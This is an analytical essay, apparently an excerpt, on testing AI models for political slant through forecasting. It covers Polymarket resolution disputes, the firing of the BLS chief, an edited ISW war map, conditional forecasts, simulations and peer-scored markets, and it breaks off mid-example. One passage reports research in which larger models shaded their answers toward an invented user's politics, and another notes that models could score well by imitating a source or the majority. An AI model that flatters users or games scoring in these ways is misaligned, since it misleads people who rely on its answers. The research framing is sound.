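In 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. The rules, reproduced in Struct's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July*, required an authentic photograph or video of him in a suit, taken and released between 22 May and 30 June. They did not define a suit, and "a consensus of credible reporting" would decide the outcome. In June, Zelenskyy appeared in an outfit that the BBC and Reuters called a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket caught in crossfire over Zelenskyy suit bet*.

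Polymarket sends disputes to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on the answer. Anyone can propose an answer, and it stands unless somebody challenges it. After a challenge, token holders stake their tokens on an answer, and the losers forfeit tokens to the winners. The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket* points out that once "no" looked likely to win, token holders had a rational reason to vote for it whatever they thought of Zelenskyy's clothes. There is also no good way to prove that the voters haven't bet on the outcome themselves.

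The voters rejected "yes" three times, with about 93%, 94% and 95% of staked tokens against it, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. Those percentages don't show how many people agreed. The market closed as a "no" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, defended the voters to Craig, a reporter for DL News, saying they had a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules.

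There was a reasonable case for "no". In May, UMA had ruled that a similar outfit, which Zelenskyy wore to a meeting in Rome, was not a suit, and the voters may have wanted to be consistent. But the question's rules named press reports as the source and did not mention earlier rulings. Shares in "yes" never traded above 20 cents in the final stage, so most of the money was bet on how UMA would rule. A model would have forecast this question better using information about how UMA tends to rule than using information about what makes an outfit a suit.

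The May ruling also appears to have decided the earlier suit question, which had a June deadline. Three of the models tested by Khandoga and colleagues were more than 90% sure that the answer to that question was "yes". Under the Brier score, a 93% forecast has a penalty of 0.86 if the answer is no and 0.005 if it is yes. Whether the token holders considered a jacket to be part of a suit therefore determined whether the forecast counted as terrible or excellent, although the models' reasoning would have been equally poor either way.

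Two disputes in 2026 were about more serious events. On 3 January, US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, at his home in Caracas. Traders had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. This time Polymarket itself interpreted the contract. According to Quartz, the company said the contract covered only an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela" and the raid did not qualify. It held to this view even though President Trump had said the United States would "run" the country. The market settled as "no", according to Brow's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as 'No'*. A related contract on US forces in Venezuela had settled as "yes", according to *Polymarket withholds payout on Venezuela invasion bet after US operation*.

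People who agreed on every detail of the raid could still disagree about whether it was an "invasion", because the contract's definition depended on what the US government intended. The president's opponents were probably more willing than supporters to use the word. If a model gave an invasion a high probability, its error might reflect a wrong forecast of American policy, or only a looser definition of the word than Polymarket's.

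In June, the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement. Polymarket's contracts on a peace deal required it to be "permanent", and *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that the agreement might not meet that condition. *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem* (Chepkova, 2026) reported that trading had reached nearly $354 million by 16 June, when the outcome was still in dispute. Nobody can know on the day of signing whether a peace will be permanent. A question about whether both governments would sign a document by a given date would have been easier to settle, but it would not have covered whether the war was over, which most people wanted to know.

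More information does not always settle a question. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a market on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform by the end of the year. The company had opened the platform to a small group of testers in November, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as going "live". Polymarket knew what it had done, but the question still went to a vote of token holders.

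These cases are famous partly because they are unusual, and most of the thousands of questions UMA has handled attract little attention. But political questions often use words like "invasion", "deal" and "peace", which the parties to a dispute deliberately define differently. Craig reported that a $7 million market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States resolved to "yes" in March 2025, although the two countries had no official agreement. A tester who copies outcomes from a betting site accepts all such rulings, including those that Bloomberg's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes as made by anonymous traders arguing in an online chatroom.

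### When the government publishes the answer

Scoring forecasts against official statistics avoids most arguments about wording. The question about inflation in 2027 will have an exact answer. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which will publish that answer, is part of the government, and people will use the figure to judge that government's record.

On 1 August 2025, the bureau reported that the US economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 (RNZ, 2025). President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, and the bureau named a long-serving official, William Wiatrowski, as acting head (Axios, *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report*, 2025). Trump wrote that the figures were "RIGGED" to make him and the Republicans look bad, and accused McEntarfer of faking job numbers before the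 2024 election to help Kamala Harris.

Bloom, Groshen and colleagues write in *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (2026) that the administration has never presented evidence for this. Groshen is a former commissioner and McEntarfer commented on the paper, so it is not a disinterested source, but Reuters also said the accusation was made without evidence. Bloom and colleagues found that a newspaper-based index of uncertainty about economic policy rose sharply after the firing. The rise could reflect a loss of trust in the figures, but the weak jobs report and new tariff rates were in the news at the same time and could also explain it.

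Critics of the forecasting proposal pointed to the firing. In their view, once the small print names the bureau as the source, a question about inflation under Trump becomes a question about what Trump's officials will report. They expected less political disagreement about that, because people who think Trump's policies will raise prices are also more likely to think that officials will hide it. The two beliefs push the forecast in opposite directions. In this invented example, the model is badly slanted but looks almost neutral:

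| | Accurate forecaster | Slanted model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that prices really rise by more than 3% | 40% | 70% |
| Chance that officials then report 3% or less | 0% | 40% |
| Chance that the official figure passes 3% | 40% | 42% |

The model forecasts 70% × 60%, or 42%. It leans 30 points left on what will happen to prices, but only two points left on the question testers can score.

The proposal's author replied that the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly. If they nearly do, the question has a political charge close to zero, and testers need more questions to measure the bias. This is correct, but the test may need a great many questions. By the standard formula for independent questions, reliably detecting a 30-point slant takes about 18 questions, while detecting a two-point slant takes about 4,000. The larger test would also find only the two-point slant. It would correctly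 measure how the model forecasts official figures but miss its forecast for people's shopping bills. To measure that, testers could ask a second question about a price index that the government doesn't compile. The slanted model would answer 70%, which would reveal its slant.

The evidence so far is against actual manipulation of the figures. Mutikani (2026) reports in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that since the firing, the bureau has announced job losses in several months and a jump in inflation linked to the war with Iran. On 7 August 2026, it published the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing. Officials falsifying figures to please the president would be unlikely to publish these. Hours after the revisions, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had worked at the bureau since 2015, as the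 bureau's new head. He has promised that career staff will approve any change in methods.

But a source can fail without anyone falsifying data. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 stopped the bureau from collecting data, and it never published an unemployment rate for October, the first such gap in its history. Monthly inflation rates for October and November are missing too. A tester with a question about October's unemployment would have had to cancel it or pick a new source after the forecasts were in. The bureau also now samples fewer prices for the inflation figure because it is short of money, and at the start of 2026 more than a third of its senior posts were estimated to be empty.

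Ordinary revisions cause a similar problem. The cuts to the May and June figures averaged 129,000 jobs a month, so a question about whether employers added more than 100,000 jobs in June could resolve "yes" on the first release and "no" after the revision. The rules have to specify which release counts. The first is a sensible choice because it is available sooner, but the revised one is usually closer to the truth.

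Political camps may also agree on a source and later stop trusting it. A president can replace the commissioner after the forecasts are due but before the figure comes out. Trump's accusation concerned figures produced under an official appointed by President Biden, and his critics now worry about figures the same agency produces under Trump.

### Maps of the front line

In a war, there may be no official figure that both sides accept. Polymarket settles its questions about territory in Ukraine with maps from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, and DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project. Khandoga and colleagues note that both maps are expert assessments, not direct observation. ISW's staff study the reports that reach them and shade an area red when they judge that Russia holds it.

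Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21* quotes the rules of one market. The answer was "yes" if ISW had shaded any part of a particular road intersection red on its map by the deadline, and it stayed "yes" even if Russia later lost the intersection.

On 15 November 2025, bettors had $1.3 million on a similar question about Myrnohrad. Just before it closed, somebody at ISW edited the map to show a Russian advance to a key intersection, although there was no other sign of one. Polymarket paid out, some bettors made profits of up to 33,000%, and the advance was gone from the map by the next morning, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*.

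ISW apologised in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and said that the edit had played no part in the official assessment. The institute then removed a researcher's name from its website, and an unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that it had fired him. The institute did not confirm this, and the published reports do not establish that whoever made the edit had placed a bet. The timing is also uncertain, because 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the false advance before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, while the institute dates the edit to the following night.

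Polymarket followed its rules when it answered "yes", although Ukraine still held the town. It had named the map as its source in advance, and the map showed the town in red. Counting even a single moment of red shading makes such mistakes more likely. If a map had a 1% chance each day of wrongly showing a capture, the chance of at least one false "yes" in 30 days would be 26%. Testers can greatly reduce this risk by requiring the shading to last for a week and counting only final maps, which ISW now marks with a note.

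Khandoga and colleagues had only three captures in their data, so a single false one would raise the total by a third.

Honest map-makers also disagree. On 29 October 2025, just before another market closed, ISW's map showed Russia in control of a railway in the city of Kupiansk, while the maps of DeepState and another project, Liveuamap, did not. A second source helps only if the rules specify what to do when sources disagree. The market rules in Struct's *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by November 30* name ISW as the main source and allow DeepState's map if ISW's is unavailable, but this fallback doesn't cover a disagreement between the two maps.

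Neither organisation asked for this role. ISW told 404 Media that it strenuously objects to people using its maps to settle bets. Meduza's *Ukrainian war-tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025) reports that the makers of a tool for Polymarket traders added DeepState's map without permission, then apologised and removed it after DeepState complained. An AI test that involved no gambling might be more welcome, but the map-maker's staff could still have money at stake if the same question is open on a betting site.

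ISW helps to decide whether the forecasts were right, and it also supplies much of the evidence for them. Khandoga and colleagues found that 51.5% of their models' explanations cited it. A model that learned to imitate ISW's judgement could therefore score well even where ISW was wrong. The models in this study showed no sign of gaining from such imitation. They correctly predicted the direction of the next price movement 50.9% of the time when they cited ISW and 61.8% when they did not, perhaps because they cited it more often on difficult questions.

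### How much each question counts

After the rulings, somebody has to combine the results and decide how much each topic counts. Suppose a model leans ten points left on economic questions and ten points right on questions about crime. In a test with 80 economic questions and 20 about crime, it appears to lean six points left. If the numbers are reversed, it appears to lean six points right, and with 50 of each it looks neutral. The model answers the same way in all three tests, and the rulings are made the same way, but no event determines how much the economy should count compared with crime.

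Counting every question equally is still a choice about how much weight each subject gets. Governments publish many more economic statistics than figures on, say, how police treat suspects, so a test that uses whatever data is available will mostly measure economic forecasting. Testers can set the weights beforehand and publish the slant for each subject, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

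### What naming the source in advance achieves

Forecasting tests therefore still need people to settle the questions. But in a well-run test, people make most of the decisions before anyone knows the outcome or the model's answer, which gives forecasting an advantage over expert panels.

A panel can also agree on its criteria in advance, as Forum AI's experts do. But a person, or a language model trained to imitate the experts, still has to apply those criteria after seeing the answer. A grader who dislikes the answer may judge it more strictly without realising. By contrast, the government statisticians who calculate the inflation rate for 2027 will probably never have heard of the test, and will not know what any model forecast.

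Under this arrangement, if inflation comes in at 2.7%, testers can't move the threshold from 3% to 2.5% to help a favourite model. They also can't switch to a friendlier source after seeing the result, or mark one company's model more harshly than another's. They can still choose a source that they already expect to favour their side, or leave out awkward questions. The arrangement also doesn't protect the source from a president who dislikes its figures for reasons unrelated to the test.

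A forecasting test most resembles a panel in unclear cases, because somebody has to make a judgement after the event. Polymarket's voters knew the odds and the sums at stake when they made theirs. Testers can do better by giving each unclear case to people who haven't seen the forecasts, have no bets on the outcome and don't know which answer would help which model.

Wrong rulings can create a false political slant. In a balanced test of 640 independent questions, about enough to detect a five-point slant, each wrong ruling moves the estimated slant by 1/640, or 0.16 points. If 32 rulings, or 5%, are wrong in the same political direction, they create a false slant of five points. Wrong rulings that favour both camps equally cancel out in the slant estimate, but they still add noise to the Brier scores.

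Bad rulings on what happened can't change the gap in slant between two models that answered the same questions, because the outcomes cancel out when the models are compared. If officials published false inflation figures for years, every model might appear to lean left, but the order of the models from left to right would stay the same. People would still have to choose the questions and decide which camp each event favours.

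### Limiting the choices people make

One remedy builds on the idea from Tetlock and colleagues that rival camps should agree on a test beforehand. Each camp could write half of the questions, with no right to veto the other half. The three people who wanted to keep the crime question out of the casino debate then couldn't do so, because the casinos' supporters would include it. The camps would still have to agree on the wording and the source, and one of them could block a question by rejecting every version, so a neutral editor would have to decide after a deadline. That editor would also be an arbiter, but would rule on how to ask a question without knowing the answer.

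Each camp will choose questions that it expects to show the models erring against it. The test is fair only if both camps are equally good at this, so testers should report the results for each camp's questions separately. Suppose a model leans eight points right on the left's questions and 12 points left on the right's. Reporting only the average, a two-point lean to the left, would hide the fact that each camp found subjects on which the model was wrong in the other's favour. It is also unclear who should speak for a camp, and a test designed by Democrats and Republicans may leave out questions on which the two parties agree but many other people disagree with them.

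Testers could instead let a program draw the questions at random from data series, as ForecastBench does with its templates. The program could set each threshold by a fixed rule, such as using last year's value, so that nobody could choose one that suited a party. But people would still choose the databases, which would consist largely of official statistics. This method would reduce biased selection but make the test more vulnerable to political pressure on statistical agencies. The test would also need to be much larger, because many of the questions would not be politically contentious.

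Distrust of a particular source is easier to handle. Testers can name two or more sources for each question and publish the model's slant as measured with each one. If two sources disagree about ten outcomes in a balanced test of 200 questions, the two estimates of slant can differ by at most five points (10/200). A model that leans 12 points left according to one source must lean at least seven points left according to the other, so readers can agree that it leans left without agreeing on which source to believe.

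This works only if the sources are reasonably independent and the testers name them before the forecasts are due. Private estimates of employment, for example, often rely on official figures for calibration, so an error in the official figures can affect both. The critic of the forecasting proposal also warned that interested parties would gladly supply measures that favour their own side. A bad measure does less harm alongside others than on its own, but somebody still has to decide which measures are good enough to include.

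Dropping every question on which the sources disagree can bias the result. Suppose Russia attacks 100 towns and captures 20. Two map-makers agree that 80 towns did not fall and that ten did, but one of them has not yet confirmed the other ten captures. If the testers drop those ten towns, ten of the remaining 90, or 11%, count as captured. A model that correctly gave every town a 20% chance will then appear to overestimate Russian success by nine percentage points.

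Sources are more likely to disagree on close or confused cases, and those may turn out differently from the clear ones, so it is better to keep the disputed questions and score them against each source's answer. Testers can more safely drop a question when none of its sources has published an answer, as happened with unemployment in October 2025, provided that they announced the rule beforehand and the reason for the gap was unrelated to what the answer would have been.

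## Contested claims that forecasts leave untested

Even if both camps accepted every question and every source, a forecasting test would cover only some of what people argue about in politics. An argument about crime in one city might include all of these claims:

| Claim | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The murder rate will fall next year | Future event | Next year's figures |
| Hiring more police cut the murder rate | Cause | An experiment, or a careful comparison with similar cities |
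| Burglary was worse in the 1990s than the records show | Past event | Old surveys or files, if any survive |
| Shoplifting is not a serious crime | Definition or value | No measurement |

Only the claim about next year's murder rate can go straight into a forecasting test. A claim about the past can sometimes go in too if new evidence is coming, as with the question about polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains, but most arguments about the past have no investigation pending. Testers can also pick one definition of a disputed word, as Polymarket did with "invasion", but the outcome can't show whether they picked the right one.

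Causal claims are the most important gap, because people usually need them to choose a policy. Gleditsch (2022), in *One without the Other?*, argues that policy recommendations are predictions, since they make claims about future consequences. But testing these predictions requires knowing what would have happened without the policy, which nobody can observe. For example, somebody who recommends hiring more police is predicting fewer murders than the city would otherwise have had. Tetlock called these missing comparisons the "elusive control groups" of policy debates.

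### The same forecast from opposite explanations

In a hypothetical city, the murder rate has fallen three years in a row. Model A attributes the decline to extra police, and Model B attributes it to a strong job market. Both predict that the trend will continue and give an 80% chance of another fall. When the rate falls again, both get a Brier score of 0.04, but they still give opposite advice to a resident who asks whether the city should hire more officers.

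Asking about the same city every year won't distinguish the models if both keep predicting that the trend will continue. Testers would need places where the two explanations lead to different forecasts, such as cities that cut their police forces while jobs were plentiful. For 100 such cities, Model A might give a 50% chance that murders will fall and Model B 80%. If murders fall in 75 of them, Model A scores 0.25 and Model B scores 0.19.

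This is some evidence for Model B's explanation, but it is weaker than it looks. Cities may have cut their police forces because crime was already falling. If so, murders would probably keep falling in many of them even if police do prevent murders.

### Why conditional forecasts are not causal

A *conditional forecast* is the probability of one event given that another happens. It seems to offer a simple test of causal claims. A tester could ask for the chance of a weak economy if the Democrats win an election and the chance if the Republicans win, then treat the difference as the effect of which party won.

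Alexander uses the 2026 midterms to illustrate the flaw. Voters might choose the Democrats because the economy is already weak, and the weakness might last into 2027. A Democratic victory would then be correlated with a weak economy in 2027, even if the Democrats did no damage.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being weak in 2026, and the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning if it is weak and 40% if it is strong. Suppose also that the chance of a weak economy in 2027 depends only on the economy in 2026.

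| Economy in 2026 | Winner | Chance of this combination | Chance of a weak economy in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Democrats | 40% | 70% |
| Weak | Republicans | 10% | 70% |
| Strong | Democrats | 20% | 20% |
| Strong | Republicans | 30% | 20% |

Two thirds of the Democrats' victories come in a weak economy, compared with a quarter of the Republicans'. The correct conditional forecast of a weak economy in 2027 is therefore 53.3% if the Democrats win and 32.5% if the Republicans win. These forecasts differ by about 21 points even though the winner has no effect on the economy.

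Scoring rules make matters worse for anyone who wants the causal answer, because a proper scoring rule rewards the best conditional probability, which here includes the misleading correlation. If a coin toss decided the election, the chance of a weak economy would be 45% whoever won. A model that gives 45% as its answer to the conditional question is right about cause and effect, but its expected Brier penalty is higher than the minimum possible, by 0.007 if the Democrats win and 0.016 if the Republicans do.

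*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, contains a more extreme case. FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5 how likely an AI-caused event was to do more than $1 billion in damage. Its forecast was 62% if the United States passed a law pausing the most advanced AI training by the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not. The model's explanation was that Congress would pass such a law so quickly only after a severe shock, and the shock would probably do the damage. Somebody who read the two forecasts as causal would instead conclude that the pause makes a disaster nearly eight times as likely.

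Testers are unlikely to be able to check the 62% forecast, because the model gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing. If they asked 1,000 independent questions with conditions this unlikely, they could expect to score about 15. Scoring therefore penalizes slant very little in such forecasts. Shifting the 62% by 20 points to suit one camp would raise the model's expected penalty by 0.04 if the law passed, which averages out to 0.0006 per question asked.

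### Two attempts to get a causal answer

FutureSearch tries to fix the problem with an instruction. It tells its forecasting system to imagine advising the person who will make the decision, and to forecast the outcome of each option separately. The company says this works when four things are true:

- a specific person is deciding
- that person supplies the context
- the decision is coming soon
- the decision is hard to reverse

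This description fits a charity deciding whether to fund an applicant, but not most political decisions, because legislatures have hundreds of members and can repeal what they pass. FutureSearch believes its system works about as well as a very good human adviser, but it bases this belief on reading the system's reasoning, not on scored causal forecasts.

Alexander also describes adding more conditions. In the election example, comparing only cases with a weak economy in 2026 gives 70% for both parties, so the false effect disappears. Ten yes-or-no conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask a person about, but a model could handle them. At least one company does something similar, although Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

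The method removes a common cause only if somebody thinks to include it as a condition. Including the wrong condition can also hide a real effect. If tariffs hurt the economy by discouraging investment, comparing only cases with the same level of investment will make the tariffs look harmless. Political camps disagree about such mechanisms, so they would probably disagree about which conditions to include. Testers could also never score the comparison directly, because only one of the 1,024 combinations can happen.

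### How well models handle conditions

Little has been published on how well AI models make conditional forecasts. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that they had tested this around late 2025. The models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and seemed not to understand the concept fully. The institute does not appear to have published the test, so the size of the gap is unknown. The experts Alexander spoke to thought models were still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, but would not guess how models compared with an average smart person. They expect a new benchmark to give a better answer within months.

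The institute's closest published result is in the original ForecastBench study. Karger and colleagues made half of their 1,000 questions by pairing two ordinary ones and asking for the probability of each combination of outcomes. One pair might be whether the US stock market will reach a record high and whether there will be a recession. Dividing the probability of both events by the probability of a recession gives a conditional forecast. If a recession has a 20% chance and both events together have a 2% chance, the chance of a record high given a recession is 10%.

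On ordinary questions, the best model had a Brier score of 0.122 and the superforecasters had 0.096. When Karger and colleagues included the paired questions, the gap roughly doubled, with 0.130 for the best model and 0.076 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters had never seen the pairs, so the researchers multiplied their probabilities for the individual events as if the events were independent. This should make the superforecasters look worse than they are.

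These were models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, and today's are much better forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, but it compared them on ordinary questions, so the result is not good evidence about conditional ones.

### Replaying history in a game

Researchers can check causal forecasts directly in a simulation, because they can rerun it with one thing changed, which they can't do with real history. IARPA took this approach in an earlier programme called FOCUS, in which hundreds of people predicted outcomes in complex simulations.

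The Forecasting Research Institute now does this with AI models in Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which rival nations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, describe the procedure:

1. Computer-controlled players play the game for 60 turns.
2. The model reads a report on the state of the game. One example has about 300 lines of tables and text, plus six maps.
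3. The model forecasts events 30 to 210 turns later, such as whether a nation called Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.
4. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy run.
5. They score the model's forecast against what happens in the changed copy.

The researchers have tried two changes, switching a nation's government to a republic and giving it 500 extra gold. The rest of the starting position is the same, so a common cause can't create a false effect as it did in the election example. When told about the change, all nine models made forecasts that were closer, on average, to the outcome in the changed game. The gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

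However, the models' ordinary forecasts of the game were poor, with average Brier scores from 0.220 to 0.313 on yes-or-no questions, where answering 50% every time would score 0.25. In a separate check, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition with no real content, and its score only changed from 0.169 to 0.165. With the change to a republic, the score was 0.360. They treat this as evidence that the model responded to the change itself and not just to the word "if". That seems right, but a score of 0.360 doesn't show that it responded well.

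The game can produce many possible futures from one saved position, and Alexander is enthusiastic about observing all of them. The published benchmark scores each forecast against only one continuation, so luck still affects the result. Lee and colleagues list repeated runs as future work. They also haven't released the ordinary conditional questions that would let them compare models' conditional and causal forecasting in the same worlds.

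Success in Freeciv may not carry over to real disputes. The computer opponents follow fixed rules, and models' rankings in the game correlated at only 0.43 with their rankings on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions. The game has still revealed a weakness that could matter in politics. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly collapse, a pattern they also point out in finance and epidemics. At the longest ranges, about half of the outcomes for nations' treasuries in the game were below a level that the model had given them only a 10% chance of falling below.

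Freeciv can measure skill at causal reasoning, but it can't reveal political slant, because no political camp cares how many cities Komi has.

### Experiments that nobody has published

Real experiments can test causal claims on subjects people care about. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so a common cause can't explain a difference between the groups except by luck. Many researchers publish a plan, called a *pre-registration*, before they have results. Testers can give a model the plan, have it forecast the effect, and score the forecast when the paper comes out.

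Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested models' forecasts with 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results came out in 2026. Nearly all the papers used randomised designs. The models had no web access, and Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had leaked through seminar abstracts, slides or the press.

GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May, and its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, a unit that makes different outcomes comparable. For a yes-or-no outcome that half of people have, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so the median error is about 2.7 points. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for predicting no effect every time and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

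The models' stated uncertainty was also reasonably accurate. Each model gave ranges that should have contained the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. Only GPT-5.1 was clearly overconfident, at 65.3%.

Several of the papers cover politically charged subjects, including support for democracy, limits on buying sugary drinks with US food aid, bans on phones in schools, and public demand for breaking up big companies. Vivalt does not appear to report whether the errors on these subjects tended to favour one political camp. Somebody could check by labelling the results by camp and averaging the signed errors, as for ordinary forecasts.

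Such a test would need more papers than Vivalt had. Reliably detecting a slant of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 67 independent papers on contested subjects (7.84 × 0.0213 ÷ 0.0025), based on the standard formula from earlier, Astra's squared error and one effect per paper. Adding questions from the same paper wouldn't reduce that number, because those questions aren't independent.

The plans can also reveal too much about the likely results. One paper examined how nursing homes choose whom to admit, and its plan included pilot results with racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points. A model could largely repeat these figures, whatever it would have predicted without them. When Vivalt removed all the papers with pilot findings, Astra's squared error rose only slightly, from 0.021 to 0.023, so pilot findings don't explain the overall result. They would matter more in a test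 of political slant that had few papers on politically charged topics.

Another study suggests that models predict less accurately on contested social subjects. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics research, but significant difficulty with those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments were already in the literature, so a model's training data may have covered some of them and inflated the 78%. Lower accuracy on these subjects also doesn't show slant, since a model can make large errors in both directions.

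A high correlation between forecasts and results doesn't rule out slant. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked GPT-4 to forecast the results of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. If GPT-4 had overestimated every effect by the same amount, the correlation would have been the same.

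Replications offer a similar test. A model's training data may include the original study, but not the result of a replication that nobody has finished. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) warns that using models to predict human behaviour can lead to bias, especially where social norms and values are involved. Testers could look for that bias by choosing studies awaiting replication, half with findings that the left likes to cite and half with findings that the right does. If a model gives the left's studies a 60% chance of replicating and the right's 40%, and half of each group replicates, it has overestimated the left's studies by ten points and underestimated the right's by ten.

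These tests score causal claims without conditional forecasts, but researchers can't randomise a country's tariffs or immigration policy. They can randomise smaller things, such as who reads a leaflet about tariffs, though a model that predicts the leaflet's effect may still be wrong about the effects of tariffs.

### Scoring answers against other answers

When there will be no outcome to check a forecast against, testers can score forecasters against each other. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and others proposed a version of this in 2021 called *reciprocal scoring*. Each forecaster predicts the typical answer of another group of skilled forecasters. If she can't coordinate with that group and expects it to work carefully towards the truth, her best strategy is to do the same.

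Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen turned the idea into a betting market in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023). Traders give their probabilities in turn, after seeing the earlier ones, and the market may close at random after each trade. The final probability then replaces the outcome, and most traders get a log score against it. The last trader has seen the most evidence, so the final probability should be a reasonable stand-in for the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, honest reporting is very nearly the best strategy if everyone expects the others to be honest.

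The method could score answers about whether last year's tariffs reduced factory employment, which no ordinary forecasting test can do. But it fails when the forecasters share a bias. Suppose the evidence supports a 40% chance that the tariffs reduced employment. Nine models trained on similar newspapers all give 60%, and a tenth correctly gives 40%. If the tester scores each answer by its squared distance from the group's median, the nine biased models get perfect scores of zero and the accurate one gets a penalty of 0.04.

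The market has the same weakness. The proof assumes that traders interpret evidence correctly, so that later traders know more than earlier ones. If every trader misreads the evidence in the same direction, the final price will be wrong in that direction too. With a final price of 60%, a trader who says 60% has a log penalty of 0.67, and one who says 40% has a penalty of 0.75. A model with no political views would learn from these scores to imitate the majority.

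Testers could choose reference forecasters from both political camps, which would at least stop models from grading one another. But those forecasters would then be an expert panel, and people who distrusted them would reject the scores. Good results on ordinary questions would be a reason to trust the forecasters, but one who predicts inflation well may still be wrong about what caused it.

Consistency checks like those of Andrews and Sarkar also need no outcomes, but a partisan whose views fit together would pass them.

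### Whether good forecasters talk truthfully

Most people ask chatbots ordinary questions about politics, rather than requesting probabilities, and get a few paragraphs of prose. A forecasting score is useful to them only if the model is about as accurate in conversation as in the test.

People's survey answers about political facts may not reflect what they believe. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under President Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under President Reagan. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) tested whether the two groups believed different things. When they offered small payments for correct answers, the gaps between the parties shrank by more than half. Paying for "don't know" answers also narrowed the gaps. Some people had apparently been using the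 survey to praise their own party or criticise the other.

Guessing may explain more of the partisan gap in factual answers than cheering for a party does. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, gave 1,253 Americans nine factual questions on subjects such as Barack Obama's birthplace and global warming. In a typical survey format with no "don't know" option, people were 35 percentage points more likely to get a question right if the correct answer suited their party. The gap fell to 21 points when the researchers added a "don't know" option, asked people not to guess, and removed a line about what other people believe. Removing that line alone had made no difference. Counting only correct answers that people were confident about halved the remaining gap.

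Shen and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the answer tend to guess in their party's favour. Other political scientists think more of the gap between the parties' answers reflects sincere beliefs. Either way, the same person can look much more or less partisan depending on how the researcher asks.

The format of a question may change a chatbot's answers, even though it has no party to cheer for and payment doesn't motivate it. Developers train models to be helpful and agreeable in conversation, and that training may affect numerical answers less. A model can also express ignorance by giving a probability of 50%, while a user who demands a yes or no pushes it to guess, perhaps toward whatever appeared most often in its training data.

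A model's answer can also depend on who is asking. In 2022, Ethan Perez and others at Anthropic gave language models a short biography of an invented user, followed by a political question. Larger models were more likely to give the answer that the user's politics suggested. Those models are now very old, and many of the questions were about opinions rather than facts. OpenAI's more recent test with charged liberal and conservative prompts didn't grade factual accuracy, so it is still unclear how much current models change their factual answers to suit the user.

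### A test that pairs forecasts with conversation

No published study appears to have compared a model's forecasts on contested questions with what it tells ordinary users about the same subjects. The comparison would be fairly simple:

1. **Ask for a forecast.** In a new session, ask for the probability that US inflation will pass 3% next year, and tell the model how the answer will be scored.
2. **Ask in plain language.** In separate sessions, ask, "Are prices going to rise much next year?" One invented user supports the president's tariffs, one opposes them, and one gives no political views.
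3. **Translate the prose.** Give the answers to readers from both parties who haven't seen the forecast and don't know which user asked. Have them estimate the probability that each answer conveys, or mark it as conveying none.
4. **Compare the numbers.** Measure the gaps between the forecast and the plain answers, and between the answers to different users.
5. **Score them later.** When the inflation figure comes out, calculate Brier scores for both the forecasts and the plain answers.

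The readers in the third step judge what an answer means and don't have to decide whether it is true. Testers can measure the gaps without waiting for the outcome, as they can when comparing two models.

In this invented example, the true chance of inflation passing 3% is 40%, and both models forecast it well:

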